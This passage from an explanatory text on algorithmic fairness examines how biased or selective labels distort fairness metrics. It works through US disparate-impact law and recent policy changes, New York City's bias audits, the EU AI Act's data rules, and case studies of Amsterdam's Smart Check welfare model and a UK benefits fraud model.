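Even a failed fairness test is hard to interpret when the labels are doubtful. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld and colleagues (2018) tested six fairness measures on data about 129,993 Americans, each with a score for how likely they were to sign up for a government service. To create biased labels, they labelled white people positive at scores of 0.3 or higher, but Black people only at 0.7 or higher. They compared the results with those from labels that used a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups.

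When Hinnefeld and colleagues made the true rates equal by using only white people's records and assigning race at random, every measure gave its best result for the unbiased data. In the original data, where 54% of white people and 12% of Black people were positive, every measure showed substantial bias even when the labels were correct, and most hardly changed when the labels became biased. The measures included the difference in average predictions and the ratio of selection rates, both closely related to independence. Someone who saw a large gap could not have told whether it came from the labels or from a real difference between the groups. The study used a single dataset, and its "true" scores were themselves predictions, but the difficulty is general.

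Before using equal opportunity as a constraint or a test, developers should therefore find out whether the labelling mistakes were random among qualified people. If managers mainly overlooked the qualified people the system also tends to reject, the true positive rate will look too high, as it did when the police missed only unflagged offenders. Developers can check for this using a sample of carefully verified labels, but not using selection rates.

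### What happens to the people selected

Independence treats every positive decision as a benefit of equal value. Weerts and colleagues object that this value often depends on the true outcome. A job interview is useful to any reasonably qualified applicant. A loan helps people who can repay it and harms people who can't. A preventive treatment with severe side effects is worthwhile only for people who would otherwise fall ill.

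The lending example shows how large the harm can be. The lender approves 50 people in group A and 32 in group B. To raise group B's approvals to 50, it must lend to 18 of the 68 people it refused, only 4 of whom would repay. At least 14 of the 18 would default, and about 17 would if the lender chose them at random. The defaulters would count as beneficiaries in an independence test but end up with debts and worse credit records.

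The lender could instead cut group A's approvals to 32. Even if it first removed all 10 borrowers who would default, it would have to refuse another 8 who would repay, and nobody in group B would be better off. Philosophers call this complaint the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection is weaker when places are limited, as with job interviews, because a place that one applicant loses can go to another.

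In medicine, enforcing independence can harm patients. Weerts and colleagues imagine a group with a higher risk of a disease because its members live in areas with little affordable, healthy food. Although the cause is unjust, independence would require equal rates of diagnosis, so doctors would diagnose fewer people in the higher-risk group and leave some who are ill untreated. In a second example, equal shares of two groups would benefit from treatment, but doctors miss more cases in one group because the disease often causes no symptoms there. Independence would require doctors to treat more people in that group without any evidence about which ones would benefit, so some would suffer side effects without benefiting.

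The same service can benefit some groups more than others. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of targeted advertising, which may show wealthy people products they can afford while offering poor people expensive short-term loans. Showing advertisements to both groups at equal rates would not benefit them equally.

Weerts and colleagues also describe a case in which adjusting selection rates works well. Suppose that prejudice lowers the performance ratings of everyone in one group by roughly the same amount, and a company uses a model that predicts those ratings to choose whom to interview. If the company lowers the threshold for that group by the same amount, it will select the members it would have selected using accurate ratings. If the groups are equally able, their selection rates will then be equal. The company can justify this adjustment because it knows how prejudice distorted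 the ratings and roughly by how much, which it could not learn from the selection rates alone.

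## What do laws and public audits measure, and do their labels support it?

American employment law starts with selection rates and turns to outcomes only if those rates differ. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Lawyers call this **disparate impact**. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes three steps in such a case:

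1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Step 1 needs no outcome labels. Steps 2 and 3 usually do, because they concern how well people do the job.

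### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with three other federal bodies in 1978. The guidelines contain a rule of thumb for step 1, based on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Hiring three more women would have raised it to 0.80.

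This is a relaxed version of independence, but the use of a ratio has odd effects.

| | Selective employer | Generous employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 10% and 7% | 90% and 75% |
| Difference | 3 points | 15 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 (fails) | 0.83 (passes) |
| Rejection rates | 90% and 93% | 10% and 25% |

The generous employer passes even though it rejects one group two and a half times as often as the other. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it involves only a few people.

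Passing is weak evidence that an employer treats people alike. In the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications described earlier, companies contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of otherwise equivalent applicants with Black names. This gap is clear evidence of discrimination, but the ratio of the two rates is about 0.92, which would pass.

### Showing that a test predicts job performance

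In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, likewise asks whether AI screening tools measure what the job requires.

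One way to answer is a validation study, which compares people's test scores with a later measure of their work, such as output or supervisors' ratings. (An employer can instead show that the test reproduces part of the job, as a typing test does for typists. That takes a careful analysis of the job but no performance records.)

A validation study can be no more reliable than its measure of job performance, and American regulators and courts recognised this long before researchers on algorithmic fairness did. Under the guidelines, employers should check whether ratings are biased against any group. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court faulted a study in which supervisors had ranked workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they had judged. The guidelines also define a test as unfair if one group scores lower but does not do correspondingly worse at the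 job, an idea close to the one in Cleary's work on college entrance tests.

Selective labels cause trouble here too, because an employer can rate only the people it hired. If it hired those with high scores, their scores will be close together and will appear to predict less than they do. Let ρ be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of hired people's scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. Under standard assumptions, the correlation among those hired is

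ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If ρ is 0.5 and the test scores of the people hired have half the spread, this gives 0.25 / 0.90, or 0.28, so a useful test can look much weaker than it is. Analysts can reverse the formula to correct for this if the employer chose people by the test score and not by something missing from the records.

### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sought to end the federal government's use of disparate impact as far as possible. It tells the EEOC to do what it properly can to stop pursuing such claims, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's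 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. In its view, disparate impact should count only where it points to likely intentional discrimination. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has for many years enforced the statute as written without finding a conflict with the Constitution, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

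The burden of proof is the most important part of the opinion for labels. The opinion treats aptitude tests and similar procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, so an employer would rarely need a validation study. But the complainant would still have to prove at step 3 that another practice works equally well. This moves the need for outcome data from the employer, which has performance records, to a rejected applicant, who has none. Even with the employer's records, a comparison could be wrong because, as Liu and colleagues point out, whether a less discriminatory alternative exists can depend on outcomes that nobody observed, such as how rejected applicants would have performed.

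The opinion doesn't change the statute, and courts don't have to follow it. However, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The commission later sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related tests.

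Two other proposals could make even selection rates harder to calculate. One would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. The other would end the annual reports on workforce make-up that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966. The EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 for the second proposal in July 2026 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Opponents say that the EEOC will lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination. Impact ratios can be calculated from the records covered by the first proposal, but not from the annual reports alone, because those show who works at a company but not who applied.

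Private plaintiffs and states can still bring disparate impact cases. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 pursue a collective disparate impact claim against Workday, which sells software for screening job applications. That claim was brought under a separate law on age discrimination. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. National Law Review therefore advises companies that operate in several states to follow the strictest state's rules and keep their validation records.

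### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or classifies job applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. However, the published ratio could help someone who sues under another law.

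An audit under Local Law 144 doesn't report true positive rates, false positive rates or precision, and it doesn't require evidence that the tool finds good workers. A tool that chose candidates at random would do very well on the audit's impact ratios, because it would select each group at about the same rate. Selective labels would make error rates unreliable, since employers see job performance only for the people they hire, but the law doesn't require a validation study even among those people.

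If a tool produces only scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a gap in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 2% / 18%, or 0.11.

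In early 2024, researchers searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools assist human judgement enough to be covered by it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of labels

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates data more closely. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 10 requires developers to train, validate and test these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must manage annotation and labelling properly and state what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination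 and take suitable steps against them.

The Act requires developers to state what their data should measure, which is close to requiring them to consider construct validity. A developer who states "health need" but uses health costs as the label has documented the mismatch. But the Act doesn't limit label error, specify how to detect it, or choose a fairness criterion.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy calculated from selective labels may misrepresent how well a system performs. For example, if a lender approves 400 of 1,000 applicants and 360 of them repay, its decisions look 90% accurate. But if half of the 600 people it refused would also have repaid, only 660 of its 1,000 decisions were correct (360 approvals and 300 refusals), which is 66%.

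To let developers compare groups, the Act allows them to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

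### Can a developer find label bias in the data alone?

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that collecting more data on small groups is often the wrong priority for a developer preparing for Article 10, though a developer might start there because representativeness is easy to measure. Its experiments removed people in the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and then tested the models on unaltered data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

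| Data and groups compared | No change | Disadvantaged group left out of training | 20% of its positive labels changed | All its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did as much harm as leaving women out completely. After the same change to unmarried people's labels, leaving that group out of training made the gap about 13 points smaller than keeping it in. Including people with bad labels can therefore be worse than excluding them, but this doesn't justify excluding them, because correcting the labels would be better still. The results may understate the value of representation where groups differ more in how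 features relate to outcomes.

The paper proposes a **data bias profile**, a set of three numbers that a developer can calculate without any outside data:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- **Proxy strength** measures how well the other features predict which group a person belongs to.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model can distinguish positive from negative labels in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

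Despite its name, the last measure is not a test of the separation criterion. It uses the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one:

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC_A − AUC_B) + (AUC_AB − AUC_BA)]

Here A is the advantaged group. AUC_AB compares positives from A with negatives from B, and AUC_BA does the reverse.

Random mistakes in B's labels make them harder to predict, so the measure rises, as it did in the researchers' tests. It can also rise when every label is correct. In the earlier example, the two groups had the same base rate, but A's scores were 0.9 and 0.1 and B's were 0.6 and 0.4. The AUC is 0.90 within A and 0.60 within B, and the two comparisons across groups are equal, so the separation difference is 0.15 without any label bias.

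The profile can also miss serious label bias. The earlier model that copied annotators' misreadings of a dialect predicts their labels perfectly in both groups, so every AUC is 1 and the separation difference is 0. A low separation difference is therefore not evidence that the labels are right, though a high one is a good reason to check a sample of them by hand. The researchers call the profile a proof of concept.

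### Amsterdam's welfare model

Few independent researchers have been able to examine how public bodies' systems behave in use, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes in its audit of a public employment agency. Amsterdam is an exception because the city gave journalists the code for Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the people involved.

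A caseworker normally reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call applicants in for interviews and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first look, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

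The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flagged application before anyone began a full investigation.

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case was "investigation-worthy". City staff admitted that this label was open to interpretation. It also existed only for people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

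Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups. This is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
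| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (one minus precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The false positive share differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on the base rate:

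false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. If the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, those with nothing wrong in their applications would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The city's criterion therefore equalizes the share of each whole group that is wrongly flagged, but not the chance that an applicant with nothing wrong is flagged.

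It does have the practical advantage of needing outcomes only for people the model flagged, as precision does. Lighthouse's false positive rates also rely on caseworkers' view that applications the model didn't flag needed no investigation. Nobody had investigated a random sample of those applications to see what caseworkers had missed.

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch people.

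To correct the gap by nationality, the team reweighted the training data. The standard method, by Kamiran and Calders, gives each case the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose 240 of 400 non-Western applicants and 270 of 600 Western applicants have a positive label, so the overall positive share is 51%. A non-Western applicant with a positive label gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.51 / 0.24 = 0.85, and a Western one gets 0.6 × 0.51 / 0.27 = 1.13. Among applicants with negative labels, the non-Western ones get the larger weight. After weighting, the positive share is 51% in both groups.

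Reweighting thus treats the groups as if their base rates were equal, as the "we're all equal" worldview assumes. Whether it helps depends on why the recorded rates differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical data with correct labels, in which a minority had a higher rate of illness. With reweighting, the share of the minority's illnesses that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed this harm. A missed case in welfare is less harmful to the applicant than a missed illness, but Amsterdam had the same problem of interpretation, because it couldn't tell from its labels whether non-Western applicants really made more errors or investigators had judged them more harshly.

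The adjustment worked on the earlier applications, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in precision grew, and so did a gap that disadvantaged parents, which the city had not examined. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed it, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

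In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low for real applications, since the training data contained far more positive cases. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If a score is calibrated on data in which 50% of cases are positive, and only 7% are positive in reality, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of

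(0.07/0.93 × 0.56/0.44) / (1 + 0.07/0.93 × 0.56/0.44) = 0.087

or about 9%. A higher threshold would have fixed this, but it wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

Chance may partly explain the difference. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10.0% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. The same relative difference would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment if both rates were higher. The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones in ways that the training data didn't reflect.

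Paul de Koning, the project manager for Smart Check, wanted about another 12 months of testing but admitted the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still contains the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do.

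### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff check the flagged requests for fraud. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, made public that December, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It didn't cover race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The department withheld details such as which nationalities the model flagged too often, because it feared fraudsters would use them.

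Unlike Amsterdam, the department has compared its model with a randomly selected control group, and reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risks. But the published findings don't include each group's true and false positive rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the disparities come from differences in fraud, the model or the way staff investigate. The department also reviews a random sample of benefit claims every year to estimate national losses from fraud and error, but these are mostly claims already in payment, not requests for advances.

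If 3% of requests were fraudulent, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 60 fraudulent ones, far too few to compare the model's miss rates across nationalities.
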